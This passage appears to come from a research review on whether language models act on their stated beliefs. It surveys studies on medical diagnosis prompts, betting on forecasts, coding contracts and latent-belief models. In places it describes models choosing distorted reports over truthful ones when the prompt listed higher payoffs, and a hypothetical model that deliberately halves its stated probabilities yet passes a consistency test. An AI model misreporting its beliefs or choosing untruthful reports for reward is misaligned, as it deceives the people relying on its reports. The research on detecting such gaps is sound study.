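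Tool calls are closer to actions than a model's answers about what it would do. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared when four models needed a tool to answer arithmetic and factual questions, given each model's own abilities, with when they called one. The two differed in up to 54 per cent of cases. Most of these mismatches arose when the model acted on its judgement of whether it needed the tool, rather than in the judgement itself. Asking a model what it would do might not reveal such failures, because it can answer without acting.

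Even a tool call may have no real-world effect. An experimenter can connect the command for ordering a blood test to a program that returns invented results, and the model may be unable to tell, because it has only the text in its context window to go on.

### Why it is hard to pay a model

Experimenters can pay people for honest reports, but a model instance has no bank account and usually ends with the conversation, so a promised payment is only more text in its prompt. Developers do use rewards in training, but those rewards are numbers that a program uses to adjust the model, which changes the agent the researcher wanted to measure.

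In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the popular advice to offer models tips or threaten them. Neither tips nor threats meaningfully changed scores on difficult academic tests. Models did much better or much worse on some individual questions, but nobody could predict which.

Models may still have preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies, and fitted a utility scale to each model's choices. On average, the scales correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. But a model can rank outcomes consistently without doing more to bring about the ones it prefers.

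Payoffs can steer a model's choices when they are part of the task. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and distorted reports under different audit rules. When the prompt listed each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff, whether or not it was truthful. They chose it much less reliably when they had to work out the payoffs from the audit rule. A model may pick the highest number in a list just because it takes that to be the task.

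In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, the February version of the paper on the medical assistant, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told models that the penalty for a stated probability would be its absolute distance from the truth, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. This rule rewards exaggeration. An agent who thinks the chance of illness is 0.3 should report 0, because her expected penalty is then 0.30, compared with 0.42 if she reports 0.3 (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3).

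GPT-5, at the higher of two reasoning levels, typically moved its reports by only about 0.06. Llama 4 Scout moved its reports by about 0.22, but it moved them just as far under a squared penalty, which rewards honesty. Neither model seems to have chosen its reports to minimise its penalty. But the prompt also asked for the model's best estimate, so GPT-5 may have been following that instruction.

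### Assuming some utility, but not which

Because they could not rely on rewards, Yamin and colleagues designed a test that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. One instance of the model reads a description of a patient and states the probability of an illness. Another makes a diagnosis from the same description. The researchers know whether the patient is ill, but neither instance has this information. They then check whether any agent that believed the stated probabilities and roughly maximised some utility could have made those choices.

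There is good reason to ask for a model's probabilities and its decisions in separate contexts. Asking for both in one context would make the model look more consistent than it is when the prompt doesn't include a stated probability. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the costs of errors that best explained each model's decisions. GPT-5 at the higher reasoning level made the best decision, given those costs and its stated probabilities, 75 per cent of the time. This rose to 100 per cent when the prompt for the decision included the probability GPT-5 had stated earlier.

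"Roughly" allows for mistakes and passing whims. In the February version, the agent adds a random amount to the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The random amounts must not depend on the patient, the truth or the agent's belief. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its expected utility. If there are two options and one's expected utility is 1 unit higher, the agent picks it about 73 per cent of the time.

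The test does not depend on that formula. It also allows for agents who distort probabilities in a regular way, such as treating a 5 per cent risk as 15 per cent, so an unusual attitude to risk can't by itself make an honest agent fail.

### No extra information in the choice

One of the test's two conditions is that the choice should give a researcher who already knows the stated probability no further information about the truth. If an agent's degree of belief reflects everything it has concluded from the evidence, any differences in how it treats patients with the same probability are random, so they can't help identify which patients are ill.

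Suppose a model states a probability of 30 per cent for each of 200 patients, but diagnoses the illness in only half of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Stated probability of illness | 30% | 30% |
| Model's diagnosis | Ill | Not ill |
| Patients who are really ill | 45 | 15 |

These reports are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients are ill. But the model diagnoses the illness in 45 of the 60 patients who have it (75 per cent) and in only 55 of the 140 who don't (39 per cent). An agent who thought that all 200 had the same chance of being ill could have separated them this well only by luck. Some information in the descriptions that is related to the illness affects the model's diagnoses but not its stated probabilities. A doctor who had only the stated probabilities would treat all the patients alike, although those the model diagnoses with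 the illness are three times as likely to have it as the others.

Correcting the stated probabilities afterwards doesn't solve this. If a model exaggerates, a researcher might convert every 30 per cent to 20 per cent, but the patients in both groups would still have the same probability. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the models' probabilities in this way and found that the failures remained.

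### Choices that shift in one direction

The other condition is that, when there are only two possible diagnoses, a model that aims to be right should choose "ill" no less often as its stated probability of illness rises. Suppose it chooses "ill" for 10 per cent of the patients to whom it gives a 20 per cent probability of illness, 80 per cent of those at 40 per cent, and 30 per cent of those at 60 per cent. No fixed weighting of missed illnesses against false alarms explains why the rate rises and then falls.

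The theory doesn't assume that an agent wants to diagnose correctly, so an agent that prefers to be wrong could technically pass by saying "ill" *less* often as the probability rises, as long as the direction is consistent.

The test is more complicated when the agent can defer the decision. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing an illness, 2 for a false alarm, and 1 for deferring, whether or not the patient is ill. To minimize its expected penalty, the agent should say "not ill" when the probability of illness is below 0.1, defer between 0.1 and 0.5, and say "ill" above 0.5. As the probability rises, the agent starts deferring and then stops, though its preferences never change.

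To deal with this, the researchers consider how much better each option is if the patient is ill than if she is healthy. In this example the difference is 2 for "ill" (no cost instead of a cost of 2), 0 for deferring and –10 for "not ill". If *q* is how often the agent picks an option at stated probability *p*, and *d* is this difference, then the average

*q*(ill) × *d*(ill) + *q*(defer) × *d*(defer) + *q*(not ill) × *d*(not ill)

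must never fall as *p* rises. Here it goes from –10 to 0 to 2. With a real model the researchers don't know the three differences, so a computer searches for any set that works. If there is none, no utilities can explain the choices.

### What a model proves by passing

A revised version of the paper proves that the data meet both conditions if and only if there is a possible agent who believes the stated probabilities, roughly maximises some utility, and produces the same pattern of reports, choices and true outcomes.

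This version defines rough maximising a little more generally. The agent sets how often it picks each option so as to maximise its average expected utility minus a penalty. The penalty depends only on these frequencies, and can be larger when the agent always picks the same option.

The proof builds an agent that believes the probabilities the model states and, at each one, picks each option as often as the model did. The condition on direction guarantees that those frequencies are optimal for some utilities and some penalty. Under the condition on extra information, the model's choices at any given stated probability were unrelated to whether the patient was ill, so the agent picks each option as often as the model did among both ill and healthy patients.

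A model that passes could be such an agent, but passing doesn't prove that it is. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent who reports random probabilities and makes random choices satisfies the condition on extra information. Its choices also don't move in the wrong direction, because they don't move at all. The same is true of a model that defers on every patient. In the follow-up study, some models almost always deferred in some of the tasks.

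Passing the test also does not rule out deliberate misreporting. Suppose a model halves every probability, so that it says 30 per cent when it believes 60, and diagnoses illness when its real belief is above 50 per cent. It passes because its real belief can be worked out from its stated one, so the choice adds no information, and because its diagnoses shift in only one direction as the stated probability rises. An observer who took its reports at face value would see it diagnosing illness above 25 per cent and conclude that it considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm. If its real beliefs are accurate, a calibration check would show that its reports are too low. By contrast, the reports in the example of the two groups pass the calibration check but fail this test.

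### Four models and four medical questions

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at minimal and high levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two of the four tasks used real data, one from heart patients' electrocardiograms and the other from an American telephone survey on diabetes. The other two, about fever and colic in children, used statistical models that a pediatrics expert had built. For each task, they drew 200 cases and gave each case to the model five times. A case might be a man aged 50 to 69 who is in hospital and has a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram.

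All 16 pairings of a model with a task failed the condition on extra information. A large enough sample can reveal even a trivial failure, so the researchers also measured how large the failures were. They trained a program to predict a model's choices from its stated probabilities, then added the true diagnoses and measured how much the prediction error fell. In the revised version, the error fell by an average of about 5 to 6 per cent for both levels of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek, and 15 per cent for Llama. For GPT-5 at the minimal level and for DeepSeek, the margin of error includes no improvement.

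The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. In the February version, the truth improved predictions of DeepSeek's choices by 23 per cent for fever but made them slightly worse for diabetes. The February averages are about 12 per cent for GPT-5 at the minimal level and 6 per cent for Llama, the reverse of their order in the other version. Both versions seem to use the same model answers, so the reversal probably comes from the prediction method. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the failures exist than that Llama's are the worst.

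The models did better on the condition about direction. In the revised version, 9 of the 16 pairings were clearly consistent with it, one clearly violated it, and six were inconclusive. In the February version, which compared the options two at a time, only Llama on diabetes showed significant reversals between "ill" and "not ill", and all the other violations involved deferring. GPT-5 at the high level had no violations of any kind.

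The models probably were not making choices in any strong sense. The prompt asked whether the model could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, and what it would decide if it had to. "Yes" meant that the patient was likely to have it. No patient was treated, and the prompt mentioned no consequences of deciding either way. A model that took the question literally would answer "Yes" whenever its probability was above 50 per cent. The failures may therefore show that two ways of asking about the same illness draw on somewhat different information, which is a weaker finding than a gap between what a model says and what it chooses.

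Imprecise reports could also explain some of the failures. When the researchers repeated a question to the same model, its answers typically varied by about 0.1. Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient is ill is 0.4 for one patient and 0.2 for another, and it happens to report 0.3 for both. If it chooses by its underlying belief, it may diagnose the illness only in the first patient. Among patients with a stated probability of 0.3, those it diagnoses will then be ill more often, even though the model did not deliberately withhold information. Smolin and Wilder, who infer a model's belief from many answers instead of one, report that the leftover information about the truth is typically small for capable models.

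### When the costs depend on the patient

The test also assumes that the utility of a diagnosis depends only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient is ill. Suppose that the patients in Group A are over 70 and those in Group B are under 50. The model wrongly believes that every patient has a 30 per cent chance of illness, and it reports that belief. It diagnoses the older patients because it thinks a missed illness would do them more harm. If older patients are in fact more likely to be ill, the model would fail the test even though it reported everything it believed about each patient's chance of illness. Yet the researchers need some such assumption, because utilities that varied freely from one patient to the next could explain any choice.

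Economists have a similar problem when they infer a government's values from whom it chooses to help. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) gives the example of a racially biased policymaker. If the analyst leaves out race, the policymaker may seem to favour people with a certain income, because income is correlated with race. The analyst can also mistake a false belief for a preference if the policymaker was wrong about what the help would achieve.

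In the February version, Yamin and colleagues tried to account for this by also giving their prediction program the patient's description. Adding the truth usually improved the program's predictions less than before, but the improvement was still statistically significant in 12 of the 16 pairings. They concluded that the description did not explain all of the inconsistency.

That conclusion is hard to accept because the model never sees the true diagnosis. If two patients have identical descriptions, the model is equally likely to choose "ill" for both, even if only one of them is. Adding the true diagnosis can therefore improve a program's predictions of the model's choices only if the program doesn't fully capture how the model uses the description. For the same reason, this check can't distinguish a model that leaves something out of its reports from one that gives some patients more weight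 than others. A more informative test would add a detail that affects the consequences of the diagnosis but not the risk of illness, such as how far the patient lives from a hospital, and see whether the model's choice changes.

For these prompts the assumption is fairly reasonable, since a question about what is likely gives a model little reason to weigh consequences. It would be much less reasonable for a model that orders real tests, because a good doctor would treat a frail patient differently from a healthy one. The wording of the prompt can also change how a model weighs consequences. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the decision prompt in the follow-up, the models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis.

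Another approach is to tell the model the costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) does this, and trains models to apply the costs in eight equivalent wordings of each case without changing their stated probabilities. It also tests whether they detect when a prompt leaves out a cost they need to decide. Without such training, a model may not use the costs it is given. When Yamin and colleagues supplied costs in the prompt, the costs implied by GPT-5's decisions moved away from the supplied ones in a quarter of the settings at the minimal level and in one out of eight at the high level.

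## How often do language models act against what they say they believe?

Yamin and colleagues looked for any set of preferences that would fit a model's decisions. Other researchers state the payoffs in the prompt, so that a given probability calls for a particular choice. For example, if a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance and can bet at odds that imply a 45 per cent chance, it should bet on the event, as long as it is trying to win.

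### Bets on the future

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, used open questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers tested three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model first gave its own probability. The researchers then showed it the forecasters' probability as a market price and asked it to bet some of an imaginary $100.

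The price for the revenue question was 0.454. A model that thinks the true probability is 0.554 should bet on "Yes", which is cheap at that price. How much it should bet depends on its goal. If it wants to maximise its expected money, it should bet all $100. If it wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which makes large losses count for more, the best share to bet is

(own probability – market price) ÷ (1 – market price),

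or $18.30 here. Pal and colleagues tried both goals.

In the first version of the paper, at most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. A coin toss would pick the favoured side half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than not betting at all would have been.

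Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain why they bet against their stated beliefs. They also weren't choosing sides at random, because the sides a model chose under the two goals were correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90. A model might reasonably revise its opinion when it sees the market price, but if it started at 0.7, saw a price of 0.45 and moved to 0.5, it should still bet on "Yes", only less. Learning from the market can therefore explain small bets, but it can explain bets on the wrong side only if the model's estimate moves past the price.

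Some models may have made the simpler mistake of always betting on the outcome they thought more likely, whatever the price. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance should bet against it when the price is 70 per cent, because "No" is then underpriced by the model's own estimate.

The instructions may also have confused the models. In the first version of their paper, Pal and colleagues say they stressed to the models that the market was fair. A model that took this to mean the price was correct had no reason to prefer either side. In the latest version, retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, they print a prompt describing the market as inefficient and instructing the model to form its own estimate before betting. That wording gives the model a reason to bet, but its new estimate may differ from its earlier one.

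### Searching, and standing by an answer

The latest version also replaces an experiment on how models revise their probabilities with one on searching. Pal and colleagues gave models 400 trivia questions and told them to either answer or, only if unsure, write a search query. A model that acts on its confidence should search less often when it is more confident. In another experiment, which appears in both versions, they told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. Such a model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident.

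The researchers sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence, then calculated how closely that ranking matched a ranking of the groups by how often the model stood by its answers. A score of 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly, and –1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The average scores over four sets of questions were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A high score shows that a model generally stood by its answers more often when it was more confident, but not how much more often. A model that stood by 90 per cent of its least confident answers and 99 per cent of its most confident ones could score 1.

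The results depend heavily on how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. For the scores above, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and compared the probabilities it gave to "T" and "F" as the next word. By this measure, Llama scored –0.89 on one set of factual questions, which means it gave up its answers more readily the more confident it was. They also asked the open models each question 100 times and counted how often the answers agreed. By that measure, Llama scored 0.64 on the same questions, which means it tended to keep the answers it was more confident in.

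The paper's third measure, a percentage that the model writes out, is a stated belief, unlike the first two. The written percentages were much better calibrated than the T-or-F probabilities, with an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.43. But they matched the models' behaviour less well, with an average consistency score of 0.36, compared with 0.47.

Asking the models for a percentage also changed their behaviour. When Pal and colleagues had the open models add a percentage to each answer, the models' consistency rose by 0.19 as measured by repeated answers, but by only 0.01 as measured by the T-or-F probabilities. Similarly, Rutström and Wilcox found that people played a game differently when they had to state a probability first.

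### Contracts to write code

Deciding whether to attempt a piece of work is closer to what developers use models for than betting on someone else's revenue is. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered Llama, GPT and Claude models contracts to write short computer programs. A model earned $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could decline any contract. Each model went through 512 series of nine contracts, with its earlier results from the same series in its context window. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them.

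Each model had to state its chance of success before deciding whether to accept a contract. All the models were overconfident and remained so after repeated failures. A model that accepts a contract because it wrongly puts its chance of success at 80 per cent will lose money, but its choice is consistent with its stated belief.

Barkan and colleagues tested how often the models' decisions agreed with their estimates. They grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had made so far and, in each group, looked for the cut-off in its estimates that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. For every model, nearly all decisions were consistent with these cut-offs. They concluded that the models choose approximately rationally given their estimates, and do badly because the estimates are too high.

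They also worked out utilities from the cut-offs, much as Ramsey would have. Suppose a model with no profit or loss so far accepts a contract when it puts the chance of success above 0.7. At exactly 0.7 it is indifferent, so 0.7 times the utility of gaining a dollar equals 0.3 times the utility lost with a dollar. Losing a dollar therefore matters about 2.3 times as much to it as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this way.

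Barkan and colleagues count the fact that every model's utility rises with its money as a further sign of rationality. But their calculation guarantees this whenever the cut-offs lie between 0 and 1, because if the value of gaining one dollar is positive, the value of every other dollar must then also be positive. The main result is also easier to achieve than it looks. If a model accepted 95 out of 100 contracts regardless of what it had said about them, a cut-off of zero would classify 95 per cent of its decisions correctly.

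The design also favours agreement between estimate and decision, because the model wrote both in one reply, with the estimate first, and could read the number before deciding. GPT-5 likewise became more consistent when Yamin and colleagues put its earlier probability in the prompt. The contract results show that models can use an estimate in their context, but not that they would decide the same way without first writing one.

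Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the most puzzling case. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose, but its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to caution about losses. Alternatively, the model may have stopped acting on its own estimates, since the instructions warned it that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. If it says 70 per cent and declines, it may care more about losing a dollar than gaining one, or it may be acting as if its chance were below 50 per cent. Its choices can't show which explanation is right, just as Beth's bets on the weather couldn't show how likely she thought rain was.

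To test whether a model declines work out of caution about losses, a researcher could offer it a lottery with known odds, such as a 70 per cent chance of winning $1 and a 30 per cent chance of losing $1. If the model accepts the lottery but declines work that it says it has a 70 per cent chance of completing, caution about losses does not explain the refusal.

### What the size of a bet adds

Some researchers use bets to find out how sure a model is without asking it for a probability. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had six models answer 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then predicted whether each answer would be correct. In half of the runs they only answered "Yes" or "No". In the other half they also started with a million fictional coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds.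 Their predictions were right 81.5 per cent of the time with coins and 79.1 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The size of the stakes was more informative:

| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

A model may give the same plain "Yes" whether it is nearly certain or barely leaning that way. The size of its stake distinguishes the two cases to some extent, but the stakes can't be read as probabilities, because predictions with the smallest stakes were still right about three times in four.

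The link between larger bets and greater accuracy may partly reflect changes between rounds rather than how sure a model was of a particular prediction. The models made 150 predictions in each of four rounds and saw the results after each round. Their accuracy rose from 75 per cent in the first round to 87 per cent in the last, while the coins they had available rose from 1 million to an average of 4.3 million. A model that divided its coins equally would have staked about 6,700 on each prediction in the first round and 29,000 in the last. Its larger bets would have been more accurate even though it staked the same amount on every prediction within a round. These changes can't account for all of the largest bets, but comparing stakes within each round would show how much of the pattern they explain.

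Todasco didn't ask for probabilities, so the pilot can't show a mismatch. A follow-up could easily look for one by asking a separate instance of the model for the probability of each prediction and checking whether the stakes still help identify the correct predictions once those probabilities are taken into account.

### Is continuing a sentence a choice?

In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) asked models multiple-choice questions about probability, such as the chance that two dice add up to 7. They also gave the models an unfinished text in which someone rolls two dice, and recorded the probability the models gave each total as the next word. The models did well on the questions, but the probabilities they gave to continuations often differed significantly from the true odds.

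One example is about Sam, a hospital worker. The prompt listed how common burnout, anxiety and depression were among surgical staff and other staff. When asked for the probability that Sam had anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B put 99.96 per cent of its probability on the correct option, which was 11 per cent. But when it had to continue a conversation about Sam's condition, it began by picking anxiety, because 13 per cent of surgical staff had it. It then calculated that Sam was more likely to have burnout (14.56 per cent) than anxiety (10.54 per cent).

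The reply about Sam is fairly close to a choice, because someone could act on the diagnosis. The dice question is different, because the right answer depends on the agent's aim. An agent trying to guess the total should say 7 every time, although 7 comes up only once in six rolls. One trying to imitate a long series of rolls should say 7 one time in six. One trying to predict what a text will say should consider what people write, and 12 may well come up more often in novels than in real rolls. All three could have identical beliefs about dice. Mondal and colleagues partly allow for this, since they would accept a model that only ranks the most likely total first, but even that standard applies only if the model's aim is to describe real dice.

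Researchers disagree about whether the probabilities a model assigns to words count as its beliefs or its behavior. Mondal and colleagues treat next-word probabilities as part of the model's behavior and contrast them with its explicit answers. Pal and colleagues instead treat the probabilities of "T" and "F" as the model's belief, which they contrast with its behavior.

### Contradictions between statements

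A model can also contradict itself without making any choice. Someone who puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 40 per cent can't consistently put the chance of rain at some point during the weekend at 30 per cent. Matta, Naphade and Zou reported in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (2026) that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31 per cent of the time. Common ways of improving calibration did not remove such contradictions. They had more success when they trained a model with penalties for probabilities that would expose it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

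Pal and colleagues also tested for contradictions of this kind in an experiment they later dropped. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements and asked for the probability that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They compared the second answer with the probability that Bayes' rule gives, using the model's first answer and its estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. The two differed substantially for all seven models. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, although the model had more information. The experiment involved no bets or decisions, so it doesn't show whether the models act on their probabilities.

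Even if a model's statements never contradicted each other, its choices could still fail to match them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes one test that checks whether any Dutch book is possible against a model's stated probabilities, and another that checks whether any single set of beliefs and utilities would explain its investments. A model could pass both if it consistently said that an event had a 30 per cent chance but consistently invested as if the chance were 60 per cent.

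### Why an average would mean little

Suppose a model always states a probability 20 percentage points higher than the one it acts on. If it weighs gains and losses equally, it accepts Barkan and colleagues' contracts when the probability it acts on is above 50 per cent, and so when its stated probability is above 70 per cent. A cut-off of 70 per cent on its stated probabilities then fits every decision, and the model appears perfectly consistent.

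If offered Pal and colleagues' bets, the same model would bet against its stated belief whenever the market price fell between the probability it acts on and the one it states. If it acts on 40 per cent and says 60, it would do this every time at a price of 50 per cent and never at a price of 20. Its rate of mismatch can therefore be anything from zero to 100 per cent, depending on the test and the prices. An average across such tests would mostly reflect which ones researchers had happened to run. Some of the published numbers also measure different things, since Pal and colleagues' 0.84 is a correlation and Matta and colleagues' 31 per cent is a rate of contradiction between statements.

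In these studies, models rarely act against their stated estimates when they write the estimate and then decide in the same reply, but they often do when they give a probability in one place and bet in another. Betting also requires them to compare their probability with a price. No experiment has yet varied the separation and the price comparison independently, so it isn't clear which matters more.

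Stronger models probably act on their stated beliefs more consistently, but not on every task. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models come significantly closer to following the prompt's rule for acting on their stated probabilities, and Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. In the latest version of their paper, Pal and colleagues report a moderate link between accuracy on a task and consistency. But Gemini 2.5 Pro stood by its confident answers less reliably than the much smaller Gemma. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be different for newer ones.

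A model can also behave the same way each time it repeats a task and still act against its stated beliefs. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that when researchers repeated a task, most models formed similar beliefs and usually made the same or a neighbouring decision. A model that overstates everything by 20 points would also show this pattern.

Most of these choices had no real consequences for the models. Pal and colleagues told theirs that no real money was changing hands. Larger imaginary stakes can still affect how consistent a model's choices are. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored how well choices fit a single set of preferences, with 1 as a perfect fit. For decisions involving risk, the Chinese model Qwen scored 0.93 when the stakes were 10 times the original and 0.80 when they were 1,000 times. In *Benchmarking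 AI risk behaviors* (2026), researchers told models that their winnings would determine how many extra processor cores they received, how strongly developers steered their later answers towards being helpful, or how much money a person got, at $10 a token. That design can show whether the promised consequences change a model's willingness to take risks. The researchers would also have to ask for a probability to show whether the consequences change how closely a model's choices match its stated beliefs.

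## Can one underlying belief explain both the words and the choices?

Suppose a model says in one context window that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of kidney disease, but in another it turns down a test that would be worth ordering at any chance above 25 per cent. The model may have two different beliefs about the patient. Or it may have one belief, near 27 per cent, that came out slightly high in the statement and slightly low in the choice, much as Wolff and Folli suggested for people. One statement and one choice aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but many about the same patient might be, because a single belief should affect all of them.

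Smolin and Wilder tested this idea by asking whether one number per case could predict a model's answers to many different questions. The number is a *latent belief*, which an observer infers statistically from some of the model's answers and choices and then uses to predict the others.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model read a short profile of someone from an American health survey and judged whether that person had chronic kidney disease. The second area was Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find the werewolves hidden among them. The model read the transcript of a game between other language models, saw what one villager knew, and judged whether another player was a werewolf. The third area was social-science experiments.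 In one, some people read an article about rising share prices and others read one about mobile networks, then everyone rated how blue-collar workers had been doing. The model judged which group gave the higher average rating.

Each case came with 16 prompts. In three of them, the model had to estimate how likely the event was, once as a number from 0 to 1, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing one of five ranges. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of those 13 prompts included a rule or payoffs to apply, and the other left the model to decide without them.

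To link the answers, Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has an unknown number *z* between 0 and 1. The probability a model states varies around *z*, with *z* as its average. For a decision such as screening,

odds of choosing to screen = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of the threshold)ᵇ

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 – *p*). The threshold is the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to screen or not, and *b* measures how sharply its choices change around that value. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If *b* is 3, the model screens a patient with a *z* of 0.3 about 83 per cent of the time, and one with a *z* of 0.1 only 8 per cent of the time. If *b* is 0.5, those figures are 57 and 40 per cent, so knowing *z* says little about what the model will do.

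The formula allows *z* to affect a choice in only one direction, as a belief would in an agent with steady preferences. Without a restriction like this, one number could "predict" any set of 16 answers, because its first 16 decimal digits could list them.

Smolin and Wilder used most of the cases to estimate the thresholds and other settings, and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they worked out *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the answers about likelihood from the decisions alone.

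They scored the predictions by *concordance*. Among pairs of patients in which the model chose to screen one and not the other, this is the share where the prediction gives the screened patient the higher chance of being screened. Guessing would score 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models in all three areas, and much lower for weak models. The choices of weak models shifted in the right direction as *z* rose but followed it only loosely, while those of strong models came close to switching at a single value.

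If a model's words came from one belief and its choices from another, two numbers per case, one for each belief, should predict its answers better than a single number. Smolin and Wilder tried using two numbers, and the predictions were almost exactly as good as with one. This is fairly direct evidence against separate beliefs, but the test would miss two beliefs that always differed by the same amount, because one number would then determine both.

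An observer may not need all 16 answers either. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance that the other answers gave together. If the full set reached a concordance of 0.90, for example, the stated probability alone would reach at least 0.86, so a doctor who sees only that number would lose little predictive information. For weak models, the stated probability was a noticeably poorer summary of what they would choose.

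### The same decision in three wordings

*Framing* is the way a decision is described, as distinct from its payoffs. Twelve of the decision prompts were really four decisions, each in three framings:

| Rule: act if the probability is at least | Bet: points won or lost | Cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | 2 times a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 4 times a false alarm |
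| 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 9 times a false alarm |
| 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 19 times a false alarm |

In the top row, let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill. The bet is worth 2 × *p* – (1 – *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 2, the average harm is 2 × *p* without screening and 1 – *p* with it, so screening does less harm when *p* is above one third. An agent that cares only about the average result should therefore treat all three prompts alike.

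Smolin and Wilder compared the probability threshold each model seemed to use with the one it should have used. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the right thresholds, and its thresholds changed little with the framing. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B was further still. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another framing.

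A model can use a different threshold for bets without holding a different belief. The models that were offered contracts to write code also seemed to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and Smolin and Wilder accept that such caution could explain the results for bets. It can't explain why a model departs from an instruction to act above 33.3 per cent, since that prompt mentions no gains or losses.

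Smolin and Wilder also tested whether an observer could predict a model's choices in a framing where the observer had never seen it choose. They estimated the settings from two framings and predicted choices in the third, then made the test harder by also switching to a new subject. Predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much less accurate for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder interpret this to mean that weaker models do have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities. Such a model would resemble someone who can tell which of two patients is more likely to be ill but has no steady idea of what 20 per cent means.

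### How much the predictions prove

The latent belief is not fully neutral between words and choices, because Smolin and Wilder fix its scale by the stated probability. If a model always states a probability 20 points higher than the one it acts on, a patient for whom it acts on a 40 per cent chance of illness gets a *z* of 0.6. When the prompt sets a threshold of 33.3 per cent, the model seems to wait until 53.3 per cent. An observer can see that something is wrong, but can't tell whether the model exaggerates its reports or applies the rule too cautiously. Ann's and Beth's bets raised the same difficulty. It is less serious for the strongest models, whose thresholds are close to the instructed ones. If they exaggerated their reports, an equal eagerness to act would have to cancel the exaggeration, so it is simpler to suppose that they act on roughly the number they state.

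More worryingly, every prompt in the experiment required the model to give its reasoning before its answer. A model that has to screen anyone above 20 per cent will probably write down an estimate and compare it with 20. In that case, the choice depends on a second stated probability, and the high scores mainly show that capable models give similar estimates each time and follow rules well. Running the same 16 prompts without written reasoning would show how much of the agreement depends on it.

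The choices were also hypothetical. In the betting prompt, the model was asked whether it would recommend accepting the bet, and in the Werewolf prompt, it was told to imagine a final vote. The results are therefore more about what models advise than about what they do with a tool that has real effects.

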